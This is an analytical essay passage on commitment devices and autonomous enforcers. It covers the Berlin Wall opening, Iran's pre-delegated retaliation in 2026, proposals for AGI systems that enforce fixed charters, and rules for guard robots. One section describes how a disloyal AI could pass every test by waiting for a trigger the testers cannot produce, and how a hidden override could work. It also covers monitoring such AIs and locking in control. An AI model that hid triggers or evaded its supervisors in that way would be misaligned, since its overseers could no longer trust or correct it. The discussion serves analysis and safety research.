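Many of the people it hit would have believed they were obeying the law, because they had heard a member of the leadership say on television that they could go. That evening even the guards did not know what the rules allowed. A more sophisticated machine might have monitored the news and stood down when the government changed its policy, but West German television reported that the border was open several hours before it opened, so the machine could have stood down too early.

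An override for the leaders might not have helped much. They did not know about the crowds until their meeting ended, and Hertle says their later decisions rested on information that was already out of date. Someone with authority to stop the gun would have needed to be at the crossing, roughly as Jäger was.

An automatic gun might have kept the crowd at home. If East Berliners had known for years that nobody could switch it off, they might have thought Schabowski's announcement was a mistake that would get people killed. But most people would probably have assumed that a government which opened its border had dealt with the guns first. Designers could also have programmed the gun to hold fire when it detected a large, unarmed crowd, but once people learned of that rule, anyone who wanted to leave would have known to cross in a large group.

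The officers' decision spared their rulers a massacre that would have been disastrous for them. At the end of October, economists had told the party leadership that the country needed billions more in West German credit to stay solvent, and Hertle argues that violent repression would have ruled it out. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, urged the East Germans not to shed blood and kept his 350,000 soldiers in their barracks. After a massacre, Krenz would have had no money and no ally willing to fight for him, and the population would have been angrier.

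But opening the border also ended the party's power. The same economists had suggested using the future of the Wall to bargain for loans, and their chief, Gerhard Schürer, warned that the party would lose this chance if people in the streets demanded an open border first. Nine days later the crowds took that chance away. Hertle calls the Wall the state's "last real collateral". Honecker had been able to decide when to give up the SM-70s in 1983, but in November 1989 his successors had nothing left to bargain with. A ruler who cared only about keeping power might conclude from Jäger's decision that he should have installed a machine, but he would still have needed a way to pay his debts.

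### How far the comparison goes

East Germany almost certainly never installed SM-70s at Bornholmer Strasse. The Stasi archive states that they were not used at the Berlin Wall. A caption in German History in Documents and Images' *Skizze einer ostdeutschen Grenzanlage* (1984) lists self-firing devices beside a sketch of a border installation in Berlin, but it describes the fortifications only in general terms, while the archive directly addresses whether the Wall had SM-70s. In any case, East Germany had removed the last SM-70 almost five years before the crowds arrived.

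The device was also built to stop one or two people climbing a fence at night. A mine explodes only once, so a crowd of 20,000 could have broken through a line of them if enough people had been willing to go first. The automatic gun in the example is much more capable than anything East Germany had.

The guards' restraint was also partly a matter of orders. On 3 April 1989, after an announcement by Honecker, they were told to stop using firearms to prevent escapes. A machine given the same instruction would not have fired in November, so the comparison depends on a machine whose rules nobody had updated, or could update. Honecker changed the guards' orders by telling them, but changing what the fence did had taken him more than a year.

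Jäger and his men also opened the gate partly out of fear. They stood an arm's length from thousands of people and did not expect to survive if the crowd turned on them. In earlier years, many guards had fired when they faced only one or two unarmed refugees and had little to fear.

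## Iran in March 2026: forces acting on instructions issued in advance

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Within hours, Iranian forces struck back at Israel and at Arab states around the Gulf. A week later Iran's president announced that the forces had orders to stop attacking the Gulf states, but they continued. Human commanders ran these forces, so the case shows the effects of pre-delegation rather than of machines. It is still a rare example of a government publicly trying to call off retaliation it had arranged in advance.

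### A force built to lose its leaders

Iran's ballistic missiles and many of its attack drones belong to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), which is separate from the regular army and answers only to the supreme leader. The Guards' plan for surviving an attack on the leadership, called "mosaic defence", spreads commanders, weapons and units across a very large country. According to Hilotin's *Iran's war doctrine revealed*, it also lets regional commanders act on their own if they lose contact with Tehran.

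Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards for the American policy group United Against Nuclear Iran, told Reuters that they developed the idea after watching Iraq's army collapse in 2003. They wanted each province to be able to defend itself and keep the regime in power there. According to the Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post, the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the war. A deputy defence minister said that every commander had named successors from three ranks, ready to replace him.

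Soviet leaders who feared the same kind of attack built Perimeter rather than give their generals as much independence as Iran gave its officers. Reuters warned that mid-ranking Iranian officers with the power to attack neighbouring states might miscalculate or widen the war, and noted that Iran had fired on Turkey, a NATO member, on 4 March.

### A halt that did not hold

On the first day of the war, Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates alone. The next day, 1 March, drones hit the Omani port of Duqm and injured one person. Oman was an odd target because it had just been mediating in nuclear talks between Iran and the United States, and Al Jazeera asked Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, to explain the attack. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as replying, "What happened in Oman was not our choice."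 He said that Iran had already told its forces to be careful about their targets. He added that military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions received in advance.

By then a three-member council was running the country until clerics could choose a new supreme leader. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, judiciary head Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and senior cleric Alireza Arafi. Pezeshkian said the council decided on 6 March that Iranian forces should stop attacking neighbouring countries unless an attack on Iran came from those countries, and that it sent the forces this decision. He announced it on television the next morning and apologised to the neighbours. He said that, with their leader and commanders dead, the armed forces had "acted on their own authority".

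In *Iran's President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*, Harisi reported dozens of attacks on Gulf states after the council's decision, including three attempts to hit a Saudi oilfield that Saturday morning. Air-raid sirens sounded in Qatar and Bahrain just after Pezeshkian apologised. That evening a fire broke out in Bahrain's capital, and people heard explosions in Dubai and Doha.

The political side of the halt collapsed just as quickly. Donald Trump announced that Iran had "surrendered" to its neighbours. Mohseni-Ejei, who sat on the council that had supposedly ordered the halt, said that severe attacks would continue (Nikounazar and Boxerman, *Iranian President's Apology Showcases Leadership Rifts*, 2026). By 8 March Pezeshkian was complaining that the enemy had misinterpreted him. He said Iran regarded its neighbours as brothers but was "forced to respond to attacks" (The New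 Arab, *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*, 2026).

### How central control returned

On the same day, Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. In his first statement, which a newsreader read out on 12 March, he promised to keep attacking the Gulf states and to use the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the route for a fifth of the world's traded oil, as leverage. Gambrell, Rising and colleagues (2026), in *Iran's new Supreme Leader warns of 'opening other fronts' in first statement*, took this as a sign that he would continue his father's strategy. Attacks on the Gulf after that date were official policy, so they don't show that Tehran had lost control of its forces.

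There were soon signs that it had not. In mid-March the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, noted that Iran had attacked no ships in the strait since 12 March and seemed to be letting some tankers bound for China and India through. Crews along the coast can let particular ships pass only if someone tells them which ones.

The ceasefire that Iran and the United States agreed late on 7 April was a harder test. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the Emirates reported attacks the next morning. Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, blamed Iran's broken communications with its troops in remote places. ACLED (2026), which keeps records of armed conflicts, instead describes the attacks as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery. Either way, the truce was largely holding by 9 April. American forces said they had hit more than 2,000 command and control sites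 by then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will 'Stay Ready'*. Iran therefore stopped its forces in a day or two through a network that was probably in much worse condition than on 7 March.

Central control had probably returned by mid-March, and clearly had by 9 April, but with the Guards' commanders at the centre instead of the president and his council. In Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026), people familiar with the leadership's discussions say Mojtaba Khamenei mostly approves what his generals have decided. Pakistani and Iranian sources named Ahmad Vahidi, the Guards' new commander, as the pivotal figure on the night of the ceasefire. He had taken over within days of his predecessor's death in the opening strikes, and Khamenei formally confirmed him in August.

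### What the attacks cost Iran

On 11 March the UN Security Council condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on Jordan and the six Gulf monarchies. Thirteen members voted in favour; China and Russia abstained. A record 135 states co-sponsored the resolution, according to the Center for Israel Education (2026). The Gulf governments had repeatedly said that they would not let American forces attack Iran from their territory. By April, ACLED found, they increasingly agreed that Iran should make concessions on its nuclear programme and long-range weapons, and Qatar had begun to demand reparations.

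The failed halt accounts for only part of this. In little more than a week, Iran had fired over 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones at the Gulf, according to The National's *It's not clear who is really in control in Iran* (2026). Its neighbours would have been furious even if the firing had stopped on 7 March. The diplomatic damage was also uneven. Oman, which Iran attacked least, kept talking to Tehran throughout, and Qatar later reopened its own channels.

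The failed halt made Iranian promises less credible. A Gulf government that heard Pezeshkian's apology in the morning and explosions in the evening had little reason to bargain with him again. In April, American negotiators similarly feared that nobody in Tehran had the power to agree to a deal, though they thought one was possible, according to Axios' *Trump gives Iran days to end power struggle, return to peace talks* (2026).

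### Why the attacks continued

The attacks may have continued because the order to stop never reached the units, because the Guards received it but would not obey, or because officials never meant the attacks to stop and only wanted to avoid blame for them. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Nobody could reach the units | The Guards would not obey | Officials were avoiding blame |
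|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 6 March | It went out, but units did not acknowledge it | Units acknowledged it and carried on | It never went out, or came with private permission to carry on |
| Later attacks | They fade as word spreads | They stop when the Guards' commanders agree | They rise and fall with the government's aims |
| Targets | They come from lists drawn up before the war | The Guards pick new ones | Political leaders approve new ones |

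Message logs and target lists would settle most of this, but they are in Iranian hands. The public evidence is less direct.

Communications were poor. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in its *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders knew what to do without orders, but that this still required some command network. Because the enemy could intercept radios and mobile phones, missile crews might have been using field telephones or even messengers. An order sent that way could easily arrive a day late, which would explain the attacks of 7 March. It would not explain weeks of attacks, given how quickly the firing died down in April.

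The case that the Guards disobeyed civilian leaders rests on three announcements. On 7 March the president said the attacks would stop, but they continued. On 17 April Araghchi said the Strait of Hormuz would reopen, but the Guards refused to reopen it and publicly denounced him. The ceasefire of 7 April, in which the Guards' commander, Vahidi, was closely involved, took hold. Three cases are not many, and the Guards had another reason to refuse in April, since the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. But the pattern is what we would expect if the Guards decided when to stop.

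This may not count as disobedience. The council had formally taken over the government, but if Vahidi actually controlled the use of force, then a missile crew that kept firing on his orders was obeying its ruler, and Pezeshkian was trying to countermand Vahidi's order.

Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argues that the first day's attacks were too large and too well coordinated to be the work of leaderless units. This is a good reply to Pezeshkian's claim that the forces had acted on their own, but a weaker one to Araghchi, because units following a prewar plan could also have fired together. Araghchi's own statements damage his account more. On 1 March he said that the attack on Oman was not Iran's choice, but on 5 March he told NBC, "We have not attacked our neighbors", and insisted that Iran had aimed only at American bases. Claiming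 that nobody is in charge is also clearly useful to a government that wants to hit its neighbours without making permanent enemies of them.

The order also allowed more attacks if someone attacked Iran from a neighbour's territory. A commander who believed that the Americans were using Gulf bases could keep firing and say that he was following the order. He would have had trouble checking, because from a bunker in southern Iran he could not tell where a bomber had taken off. Some of the bombers that struck Iran flew from Missouri and others from an airfield in England.

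The attack on Oman may have been a local mistake. Iran hit Oman less than any other Gulf state over the following weeks, which fits Araghchi's statement that the forces had orders to be careful. The most likely explanation for the attacks elsewhere in the Gulf is that the Guards did not want to stop and at least one member of the council agreed with them. Lost messages could explain the attacks in the first hours, but by late June the Guards were openly claiming attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

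### A threat that did not deter

Mosaic defence was meant as a warning that Iran would retaliate even if its enemies killed its leaders. They killed the leaders anyway, and they probably knew the risk, since Western military institutes had studied the doctrine for years and Tehran had repeatedly threatened to turn any war into a regional one.

The threat may have been believable but too small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker values destroying Iran's missiles and nuclear sites at 20 and the harm from retaliation at 12. If he thinks killing the leaders will cut the chance of retaliation to 50 per cent, attacking is worth 14 to him. If he believes mosaic defence would keep the chance at 90 per cent, attacking is worth 9.2, and even certain retaliation leaves him with 8. Making a threat more certain cannot deter someone who would attack even if punishment were guaranteed. Kahn's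 Doomsday Machine did not have this problem, because no gain could make up for the end of the world.

The doctrine may have done more once the war had begun. The strikes failed to topple the government, and oil rose above $100 a barrel. In April Trump chose more diplomacy over a massive strike on Iran's energy industry. Several American officials and associates of Trump thought he wanted to leave an unpopular war, although they also said he believed force had achieved all it could. A further ceasefire deal, in June, soon fell apart. In August, according to *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Keath and Rising, 2026), Iran's leaders may have been expecting another assault once the United States had replaced the interceptors it had used. Continued fire therefore seems to have made the war more expensive for Washington and perhaps shorter, but it did not end the conflict.

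It is hard to know how much of this endurance came from letting local commanders decide for themselves, because mosaic defence also provided for the quick replacement of dead commanders, and Vahidi was attending every high-level meeting within days. Replacing commanders preserves a chain of command that can later order a stop, whereas local autonomy keeps units firing after the chain has broken and nobody can stop them.

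Iran also hoped that attacking the Gulf states would make them press Trump to end the bombing, and Mojtaba Khamenei told them to shut the American bases on their soil. But if the units really were isolated, as Araghchi claimed, a Gulf ruler who closed a base could not expect the drone attacks to stop. Araghchi's claim made retaliation against the United States look harder to prevent, but also made any bargain with Iran look less reliable.

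### If machines had held the missiles

Suppose autonomous enforcers had controlled the launchers, with the same general instructions and a way to receive a stop order. They would have obeyed a valid stop order that reached them on 6 March, without resenting the president's apology or weighing his authority against Vahidi's. But someone would have had to decide beforehand whose order was valid after the supreme leader's death. If only the Guards had the codes, Pezeshkian would have been as powerless as he was with human crews. If the council had the codes, Mohseni-Ejei might have refused to let Pezeshkian use them.

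Machines would also have kept firing more reliably. A senior Israeli officer said in March that Iranian missile crews were afraid to go outside and that some men had deserted or refused orders. The claim serves Israel's interests, but it is plausible because American and Israeli aircraft were hunting the launchers. Iran's human enforcers may have disobeyed in ways a machine would not, with some firing when the president wanted them to stop and others hiding when the Guards wanted them to fire.

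If a dead telephone line kept the stop order from reaching a commander, he could still have heard Pezeshkian on television, guessed that the policy had changed, and held his fire while a messenger went to check. We don't know whether any commander did this. A machine with no working link would have kept following its prewar instructions until it ran out of missiles or someone destroyed it.

Programming the machine to act on news reports would have been risky, as it would have been at the Berlin Wall. On 7 March the president announced a halt and the head of the judiciary promised more attacks, and on 8 March the president backed away from what he had said. The enemy could also have broadcast a fake announcement. People who hear contradictory reports can ask who is really in charge, and in Iran that March most of them would probably have correctly said the Guards.

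A leader can delegate the power to stop fighting as well as the power to fire. After Iran's twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, Araghchi said that the Supreme National Security Council had obtained Khamenei's permission for a ceasefire in advance. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, points out that this made the ceasefire legitimate even though the council could not reach Khamenei when Iran accepted it. Someone still had to judge whether an offer was acceptable. A machine with the same permission would need a definition of a ceasefire, and in April 2026 the governments involved could not agree on whether their ceasefire covered the fighting in Lebanon.

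## Proposals for AI systems that enforce a fixed charter

If machines had controlled Iran's missiles, they could have followed only instructions written before the war. Some researchers think future AI could instead work out what the writers of a charter meant and apply it to situations they never foresaw. If such a system also controlled the police and the army, it would be an autonomous enforcer triggered by any breach of the charter, including one by the ruler who wrote it.

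Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue at length that such an arrangement could last. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that people could then use AGI to build institutions that pursued any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years, such as keeping future decisions democratic, banning certain weapons or making sure that people revere a particular religion. They focus on whether this is feasible and discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to do it, but they warn that an institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential catastrophe.

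In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) condenses the argument into four steps. He first assumes that one country, company or alliance already dominates the world militarily.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the charter and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building all police and military machines to obey the charter and accept the AGI's rulings.
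3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs in daily use are still faithful to the charter after everything they have learned.

A single country could do the same within its borders, but the charter would last only as long as the country could defend itself.

### Keeping the goal unchanged

Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation thinks differently, whereas a computer file can be kept unchanged. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If there are three copies and the majority version is kept, the chance of keeping the wrong version is at most about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, and a meteorite that hit a data centre would destroy every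 copy inside. Finnveden and his colleagues would therefore spread the copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could erase them all.

Preserving a text does not settle what it means. People still read the Bible, but they cannot ask the people who wrote it about technologies invented since. With AGI, the founders of a charter could spend years explaining to an AI how they would handle awkward cases, then save a copy and restart it whenever a dispute arose. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court, and says the ghosts' views would be decisive.

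A restarted copy would know nothing about events since the founders saved it, so whoever briefed it would have considerable influence over its ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, letting some advise on how to brief the rest, and comparing their answers. This should expose a slanted summary, but not false evidence that every copy received. A ruler could therefore try to deceive the copies, much as the owner of a Doomsday Machine could feed false signals to its sensors.

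The AIs that did the daily work would have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals. The institution could reset them often, have less experienced copies supervise them and test them in simulated crises. But a disloyal AI could pass every test by waiting for a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is practically impossible. A ruler could hide an override the same way, by keeping the factors secret. Finnveden and his colleagues would put an AI under extra supervision when it received an input like this, and would use tools that reveal its internal computations. They think such tools will probably become good enough.

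Some new argument might still persuade the AIs to abandon the charter, or leave them in a disagreement that nobody could resolve. To prevent this, a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, or even stop all philosophical or technological progress. Finnveden and his colleagues hope that few institutions would go that far, but if one did, its charter could survive because nobody was allowed to discover what was wrong with it.

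They are fairly confident that AGI could preserve a goal and defend the institution that pursued it. They are less sure that anyone could give an AI exactly the intended goal and keep it fixed, though they know of no convincing reason it would be impossible. The first attempt would matter most, because reloading the original AI cannot help if it misinterpreted the charter.

### Keeping control of force

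Governments also fall when foreign armies invade or their own soldiers change sides. Finnveden and his colleagues set aside the first danger by assuming that the institution already dominates the world. AGI would remove the second, because machines would do all the work the institution depended on, from fighting to producing electricity. People could no longer bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for signs of an attack.

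In principle, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or almost $88,000 a year for each person watched. That is far more than most people earn, so this part of the argument depends on computing becoming much cheaper or the world becoming much richer. Finnveden and his colleagues expect AGI to bring about both. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons that could threaten the institution and from leaving Earth to found a rival.

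### Promises as well as threats

The charter described so far resembles a threat against anyone who breaks it. But rulers also need people to believe their promises. People doubt promises and threats for much the same reason, which is that the ruler may do better by not following through when the time comes.

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) studies a leader who needs captains to fight for him. He can reward them only after he wins, when he no longer needs them until the next challenger appears. In Myerson's numerical example, taking his unit of time to be a year, the ruler of an island collects an income of 90 a year. A challenger with 30 captains arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs each captain 5. A leader who also has 30 captains wins half the time. His captains will fight only if each expects at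 least 2.5 a year afterwards, so he must pay them at least 75 a year in total, leaving him at most 15.

The table shows what the leader can expect over his whole career, with future income discounted at 5 per cent a year.

| | Before the battle for power | After winning it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader must pay his captains | 50 | 100 |
| Leader is free to cheat them | 0 | 360 |

Once in power, he would rather keep the whole 90 until a challenger overthrows him, which is worth 360, than pay his captains and get 100. The captains foresee this, so they do not fight for a leader who is free to cheat them, and he never comes to power. He therefore has good reason to bind himself before the battle, though he will regret it afterwards.

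Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet, learn how the leader has treated each of them, and can turn against him together. In this example they must be able to depose him at once, so that he gains nothing by cheating. If they could only stay at home when the next challenger arrived, he would still enjoy his 360 until then. Myerson finds that when leaders compete for power, a leader without such a court may be unable to recruit anybody.

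An AI enforcer could do the court's job. Its charter might require it to pay the captains directly from the treasury and to remove any ruler who interfered. A leader would accept this, as he would accept a court, because he needs an army. Myerson points out that a leader may be able to keep his courtiers' trust while cheating people they regard as outsiders. An AI could protect those outsiders as reliably as it protects the captains, but only if someone with enough bargaining power had insisted that the charter include them.

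Lenders have the same difficulty with rulers. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 for one year. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders were not repaid until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that concern for his reputation does not reliably make a king keep his promises. A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, but he cares much less about future loans if he may lose his throne in a war.

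North and Weingast think England solved the problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will or change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on long-term loans. The Crown had reason to respect these limits because Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings and Parliament now gave it enough tax revenue. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697.

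William's war with France explains why he wanted to borrow so much, but not why people were willing to lend. Still, critics dispute the evidence for a sudden change. According to Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, they date the most important reforms to before 1688 and find no sharp improvement afterwards in interest rates on government debt or the enforcement of property rights. Cox himself credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

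An AI that collected the taxes and paid the interest could have protected James's lenders without using force, provided the king could not send soldiers to seize the treasury. If he could, the AI would have needed enough force to stop them. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. If she is right, an AI that only publicised a ruler's broken promises, or that his own engineers could switch off, would do very little to restrain him.

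### Bargains between governments

An AI that enforces an agreement between two parties is a commitment technology that binds both. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with very different values could design an AI together, build their compromise into its goals and give it the weapons to enforce that compromise.

Building one machine together could help the two governments that got nothing when each built its own to claim most of the income from a strait. The shared machine would attack whichever government tried to take more than half, so each would get 5 and neither could gain by breaking the agreement. But the machine would have to be strong enough to defeat either government, so both would be trusting it with their survival.

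MacAskill thinks countries could make binding treaties this way if each could verify that all the police and military AIs on both sides were loyal to the treaty. He expects some of these treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to benefit both sides by sparing them the losses of conflict. Inspectors who could read an AI's goals in its code would solve part of the hidden override problem, but they would still have to check that they had seen every AI, that the ones they had examined were the ones in use, and that nobody could cut off the AIs' power.

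*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal, in which a government's AI agents would carry out its instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent restrains its government by refusing, so it doesn't need the power to attack anyone. The weakness is that the government can give the same order to a human soldier or to an AI without this rule.

### Rulers who no longer need supporters

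Myerson's leader accepts limits on his power because he needs captains, and machines that can fight may remove that need. The political scientist Heather Roff made this argument about autonomous weapons in a 2016 post for Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics. Dictators have always had to reward the people who do their violence for them, and these people, unlike machines, can ask for more pay or change their minds about a policy. Roff suggested that a ruler with enough autonomous weapons could intimidate even his inner circle instead of paying it.

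In Myerson's example, a ruler whose machines defeated every challenger at no cost could keep the whole 90 a year forever, which is worth 1,800. If he kept paying his captains, he would have only 15 a year, worth 300. He would not need to worry if they threatened to stay at home. A charter enforcer could still make him pay them, but he would have no reason to accept one, since it would cost him 75 a year and get him nothing he needed.

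The same reasoning applies to the rest of the population. Myerson notes that military competition has often led states to extend political rights to secure the loyalty of larger armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that states serve people partly because they need them. AI could therefore make it much easier for a ruler to bind himself while leaving him with much less reason to do so.

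A ruler's supporters would have the most leverage before he switched the machines on, while he still needed their help to win power or build the machines. They could refuse to help unless the charter protected them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that some agreements to share power after AGI will be feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up research. But a ruler already in power might not need anyone's help, because he might be able to buy autonomous weapons, which Roff expected to spread around the world, partly through black markets.

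The opposing view is that AI would make dictators less secure. Roff considered the objections that leaders will always need large bureaucracies and that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance. She replied that every past system of oppression had relied on people, so history may be a poor guide to one that did not. A stronger objection is that a ruler with 100,000 police officers can survive the treachery of a few, but if all his forces run on the same software, one engineer with the right password might take control of them all. Finnveden and his colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a hack that did little harm in a decentralised world might be disastrous in a centralised one.

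Both views could be right, because automation could protect a ruler from crowds and mutinies while exposing him to the people who maintained his machines. A commenter on Roff's post pointed out that a ruler could keep the operators of riot-control robots unarmed in a few buildings, watched by a few armed loyalists. He would still have to keep the guards and engineers happy, but they could be a very small group, with little reason to demand anything for the public.

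### Who may change the charter

Finnveden and his colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as changes made through democratic votes or moral reflection. They do not recommend an unchangeable list of rules. MacAskill takes a similar position, according to the summary in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. He would lock in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiment, and he compares this to the convention that wrote the American constitution.

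These proposals need an amendment procedure, and whoever controls that procedure can override the charter. If the ruler can amend the charter alone, he can release himself from it whenever he likes, as Hobbes's sovereign can. But if nobody can amend it, its mistakes are permanent. If the captains' charter guaranteed them and their heirs 75 of the island's 90 forever, the AI would keep paying their great-grandchildren for one battle, even during a famine.

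The usual compromise is to require several bodies to agree. North and Weingast say the settlement of 1688 worked this way. The Crown could still change its commitments in an emergency, but only with Parliament's consent. The drawback is that this requirement also blocks some good amendments. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler has a 20 per cent chance of bullying any one body into approving a bad amendment, and each body has an 80 per cent chance of approving a good one. If three bodies must agree and they decide independently, a bad amendment passes less than 1 per cent of the time, but a good one passes only about half the time.

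The independence of these bodies is hard to preserve because a ruler can change who sits in them. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to English boroughs, which let it exclude much of the opposition from voting. In the middle of the decade, these boroughs returned 104 members to Parliament, only one of whom belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the king. An AI that checked only whether Parliament had followed the correct procedure would have accepted whatever these members passed. To prevent this, it would also have to protect the rules about who could vote in elections, and somebody would have to decide whether those rules could ever change.

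The dilemma is milder for promises than for threats. A charter can let the person who received a promise release the ruler from it without weakening the promise much. The ruler's lenders, for example, will not usually cancel his debt unless he offers them something better. But letting both sides amend the charter by agreement would undermine a threat. In the strike example, both sides prefer a concession to shooting, so they would cancel the threat every time, and the strikers would know this before they walked out. An AI charter that people can change by agreement is therefore much better suited to keeping a ruler's promises than to carrying out his threats.

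The AI would need a way to recognise real agreement. After 1617, James I kept his lenders' money without openly repudiating the loan, because the lenders nominally agreed each year to renew it.

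## What a ruler must decide before deployment

A ruler who commands soldiers can give a vague order and correct it later. If he tells them to guard a building and it catches fire, he can then tell them to let the fire brigade through. If he instead deploys an autonomous enforcer with no override and no procedure for amending its rules, he cannot correct its instructions later, so he has to decide how it should treat the fire brigade before the engineers finish the program.

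### Instructions that nobody can complete

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every possible situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and describing even the foreseeable cases would take too long. Contracts still work tolerably well because somebody can fill the gaps afterwards. If a builder promises an oak floor and then cannot get any oak, he and his client can agree on another wood, or a court can decide what he owes.

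No ruler can decide in advance what a machine that ignores later orders should do in every situation. Ten yes-or-no facts about a scene, such as whether a building is on fire and whether the crowd is armed, can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. The ruler therefore has to write general rules and accept whatever they produce in the cases he did not consider.

These gaps are harder to spot than gaps in a contract. When a contract does not cover a case, the parties usually notice because they don't know what to do. A rule like "keep everyone out" covers every case, including those its author would have treated differently if he had thought of them. Testing the program for cases where it gives no answer would therefore not reveal the problem.

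### The guarded building

A ruler might dissolve parliament and surround its building with armed robots programmed to keep everyone out. The robots would warn anyone who climbed the steps and shoot anyone who kept going.

The ruler chose this rule with a riot in mind. If a crowd storms the building anyway, the robots shoot the people in front, including some who cannot turn back because others are pushing from behind. He would want the shooting to stop once the crowd began to retreat. He could tell the robots to spare anyone with their back to the building, but attackers would soon learn to avoid being shot by climbing the steps backwards.

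If the building catches fire, robots with orders to let no one in will shoot the fire crew. The ruler would want to make an exception for the crew, but if the robots admit people in uniform who arrive in a fire engine, plotters can start a fire and steal an engine. He could also require a code from the fire station, and the plotters would then have to bribe somebody who works there. It might be better to install sprinklers and make no exception.

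Suppose the ruler agrees with the opposition to reopen parliament. The robots would still shoot the new members as they arrived. He could have programmed them to stand down when both sides signed an agreement, but a ruler facing an angry crowd would sign at once, and the crowd would know this in advance. If the robots instead stand down thirty days after the signing, people who storm the building today still face force, but a peaceful handover can go ahead next month. This delay would not stop an opposition willing to besiege the ruler's palace until he signed and then wait.

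The ruler must also decide whether the robots guarding parliament should let him in. If a mob chases him across the capital, parliament is the safest place to go, but the robots will shoot him on the steps unless they make an exception for him. If they recognize him by his face, others could disguise themselves as him, and plotters could march him to the door at gunpoint and go in with him.

The rule works worst if plotters were hiding in the building when he activated the robots. The robots leave the plotters alone because they are already inside, and shoot the loyal troops who come to remove them. He could let the robots admit his own troops, but those troops may be plotting against him. He could also have the robots clear the building first, but they would then need a way to tell a plotter from a caretaker.

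Attackers will choose whichever exception is easiest to exploit. If a fake fire crew has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the robots and a man disguised as the ruler has a 30 per cent chance, an attacker who knows this will dress up as the ruler and face a 70 per cent chance of force. That would deter a protester who would gain 5 by getting in and lose 10 if the robots shot him, because he is deterred by any chance above one third. A plotter who would gain 30 from seizing the building, and lose the same 10 if shot, is deterred only by a chance above 75 per cent, so he goes ahead. Removing the exception for the ruler would raise the chance of force to 90 per cent and deter the plotter, but the ruler would lose his refuge.

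### When to shoot, how hard and for how long

The ruler also has to decide where the forbidden area begins. If the line is at the doors, the robots have only seconds to stop an attacker. A line at the edge of the square gives them more time but catches people on their way to work.

The ruler then has to choose how much force to use. Tear gas might deter sightseers but not plotters, and rifles would kill both. The robots could start with tear gas and move on to rifles, but each increase in force would need its own triggering condition. People would also test the milder stages to find out how far they could go.

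The program also needs a stopping condition. The SM-70 on the East German border had a crude one, since it could explode only once. A robot with a full magazine could be programmed to fire until the steps are clear, but it might then keep shooting wounded people who are unable to leave. If it stops after killing a set number of people, a determined crowd could count the deaths and advance once it reaches the limit. If it has no limit, a faulty sensor could keep it firing until it runs out of ammunition.

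Even a machine that takes no orders may need to identify the ruler, if only to avoid shooting him. A program that identifies him by name will not recognise his successor, while one that identifies him by office will recognise anyone who seizes the office. A secret key would be easy to pass to a successor but also easy to steal. Iran's failed halt in March 2026 showed that even people who can ask questions can find it hard to tell who is in charge after a leader has died.

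### What the ruler can still do

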